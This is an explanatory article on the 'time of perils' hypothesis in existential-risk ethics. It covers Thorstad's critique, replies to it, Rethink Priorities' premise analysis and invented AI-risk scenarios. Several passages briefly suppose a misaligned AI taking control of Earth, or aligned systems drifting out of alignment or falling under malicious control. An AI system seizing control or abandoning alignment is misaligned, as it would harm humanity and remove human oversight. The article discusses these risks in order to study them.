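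Thorstad makes a related point about very long futures in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023). Bostrom had calculated the value of a tiny increase in the chance that people remain on Earth for a billion years. Thorstad points out that even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving that long requires a risk of less than about two in a million per century. A 50% chance requires a risk of about one in 14 million per century.

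### Wisdom, growth and space

Thorstad doubts that risk will fall that far. People who think risk is high usually blame powerful new technology, and future technology will be even more powerful, so by their reasoning risk should rise. He considers three arguments that it will fall instead.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Ord describes humanity as a young agent that could develop virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that they offer few details about how this would happen or how much it would help. For example, a country with 5 percent of the world's population might ignore the other 95 percent of the people whom a catastrophe would kill. A united world would count everyone, which would make preventing the catastrophe at most twenty times as important as it was to the country alone. Thorstad thinks the hypothesis needs a much larger change than that.

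Sagan also thought that surviving civilisations would have to settle space. An asteroid is very unlikely to hit two planets in quick succession, so settlements would protect people from natural disasters. But by Ord's own estimates, natural disasters are a tiny part of the risk. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop an AI that had taken control of Earth. Settlements around distant stars might be safer because they take so long to reach, but people could not build them for many millennia, which is too late for the time of perils to be short.

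Thorstad considers economic growth one of the best arguments that the present is a temporary period of high risk. He criticised an earlier version of the argument by Aschenbrenner, in which risk came from consumption. He objected that this fits carbon emissions, but the dangers that worry people most come from technology itself. He also noted that safety technology can be dangerous, since a system that can deflect an asteroid away from Earth could also deflect one towards it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their current model addresses his criticism. It does address the first objection, because technology in this model raises the hazard directly.

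Their model is still open to his objection that governments will not spend the best amount on safety. When one country reduces existential risk, every country benefits, so each would prefer the others to pay, and people not yet born cannot vote. A lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026) likewise gives global public goods and costs to later generations as reasons to expect governments to spend too little on these risks.

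Thorstad leaves out the argument that AI would end the danger, saying in a footnote that it raises too many questions for one paper. That is reasonable for a paper on existential risk in general, but it leaves a large gap, because many defenders of the hypothesis rely mainly on AI. His criticisms of the other arguments therefore do not show that the hypothesis is false. In a forum discussion, he explained that when he calls the arguments inconclusive, he wants readers to decide for themselves how weak they are.

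### Replies to Thorstad

Defenders of the hypothesis can accept that it is uncertain and still think it should guide what people do. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the risk is 20 percent per century for two centuries and then falls to 0.01 percent per century, and a 99 percent chance that it stays at 20 percent forever. A 10 percent cut in this century's risk is then worth about 1.7 centuries on average, 17 times what it would be worth if the risk were certain to stay at 20 percent.

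This reply becomes less convincing as the probability shrinks. If the later future is assumed to be safe enough, even a one-in-a-billion chance that the hypothesis is true could outweigh everything else, and many people are unwilling to base decisions on such small chances. Thorstad also answers that a high enough probability has to be supported by an argument for the hypothesis, not just assumed. The reply also concerns the value of reducing risk, not the total risk. If the hypothesis has a 1 percent chance of being true and the alternative is a permanent 20 percent risk, eventual catastrophe is still at least 99 percent likely.

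The alternatives to a temporary period of high risk also need arguments. Risk cannot always have been 20 percent a century, because our species has survived for about 3,000 centuries. So anyone who thinks risk is high now believes that it changed recently, and needs a reason to think it will not change again. This counts against treating permanent danger as the default. But risk could also fluctuate or fall only a little, and neither would make a long future likely.

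Uncertainty about the level of risk also makes long survival more likely than the average risk suggests. Suppose the risk per century is equally likely to be 20 percent or 0.01 percent. The average is about 10 percent, and if the risk stayed at that level, the chance of surviving twenty centuries would be 12 percent. The true chance is about 50 percent, because humanity would almost certainly survive if the risk were 0.01 percent.

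Another reply is that risk per century is the wrong unit. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, treats superintelligence as a single trial that people either survive or do not. Suppose the transition to superintelligence has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the transition has a 50 percent chance of happening in each century until it occurs. The chance that AI causes a catastrophe is then 10 percent in the first century, 5 percent in the second, 2.5 percent in the third and so on, for a total of 20 percent. Someone who assumed that the first century's 10 percent risk applied to every later century would wrongly conclude that catastrophe was certain eventually.

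A century is also too long a unit for questions about AI, because most of the risk might fall within a few years. Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?* extends Ord's model partly for such reasons, and its technical companion by Muñoz Morán, *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, allows the risk to vary over time in more complicated ways. But measuring risk over shorter periods cannot show that the transition happens only once. Nuclear weapons also arrived in a single transition, and the danger from them has continued for more than eighty years. The danger from AI would continue too if people had to keep controlling dangerous systems after surviving the first one.

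### What would have to be true of AI?

*Charting the precipice*, a 2023 Rethink Priorities report by David Bernard, examines the argument that Thorstad left out. It breaks the AI version of the hypothesis into 18 premises. These cover whether AI is a serious danger now, whether aligned AI would end the danger, whether the future would be good, and whether people should value distant lives as much as the argument requires. If the argument needed every premise and each had an independent 75 percent chance of being true, it would have a 0.56 percent chance of succeeding. At 50 percent each, the chance would be 0.0004 percent.

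Rethink Priorities warns against taking these figures literally. Some premises may be unnecessary, and many are linked. For example, an AI powerful enough to stop engineered pandemics is probably also powerful enough to stop a misaligned rival. Multiplying the two probabilities as if they were independent therefore gives too low a result. The report also leaves out ways for the danger to end that don't involve AI.

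Most of the 18 premises concern the value of the future or the size of the present danger. Only five concern whether aligned AI would keep risk low:

- It can deal with the other existential risks.
- It can stop misaligned AI that others build later.
- It stays aligned indefinitely.
- Malicious people never gain control of it.
- No unforeseen danger destroys humanity first.

If these five were independent, the chance that all five hold would be 3 percent at 50 percent each, 24 percent at 75 percent each, and 59 percent at 90 percent each. The hypothesis is therefore much more plausible as a claim about risk than as part of an argument that reducing risk matters more than everything else.

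The premises that the system will stay aligned and out of malicious control seem the hardest to establish, because both have to hold for as long as humanity depends on it. Even a one-in-a-thousand annual chance of either failing irreversibly would bring back a permanent risk. Protection could also require a lot of surveillance, and Rethink Priorities asks how much freedom people would have to give up for it.

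Some people doubt that the present is so dangerous. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges leading arguments that AI is an existential risk. Since many people consider AI the largest such risk this century, a successful challenge would weaken the claim that humanity is in a time of perils.

### Three possible futures for AI risk

In three invented examples, AI has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in each of the first ten years. In the *short peak* example, that chance then halves every year. In the *long plateau* example, it stays at 2 percent until year 100 and then halves every year. In the *permanent risk* example, it drops to 0.1 percent after ten years and never falls further.

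| | Chance of catastrophe by year 10 | By year 100 | By year 1,000 | For all time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short peak | 18% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Long plateau | 18% | 86% | 87% | 87% |
| Permanent risk | 18% | 25% | 70% | 100% |

The total risk is finite for the short peak and the plateau, but it is much larger for the plateau because the danger lasts ten times as long. Only the permanent risk makes catastrophe certain, yet over the first century it resembles the short peak much more closely than the plateau does. All three are identical for the first ten years, so nobody could tell them apart from those years alone.

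Safety work in those ten years reduces the total chance of catastrophe most in the short peak. If developers halved the hazard during that decade and changed nothing later, the total chance would fall from 20 to 11 percent in the short peak, but only from 87 to 85 percent in the long plateau. With the permanent risk, catastrophe would still be certain eventually, but the chance that it had already happened would reach 50 percent around year 600 instead of year 500.

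A short peak in risk is also hard to achieve while AI use grows. If use grew tenfold a year, developers would have to make each deployment twenty times safer every year to halve the yearly hazard. They would need less learning if growth slowed, or if an aligned AI prevented other systems from causing a catastrophe.
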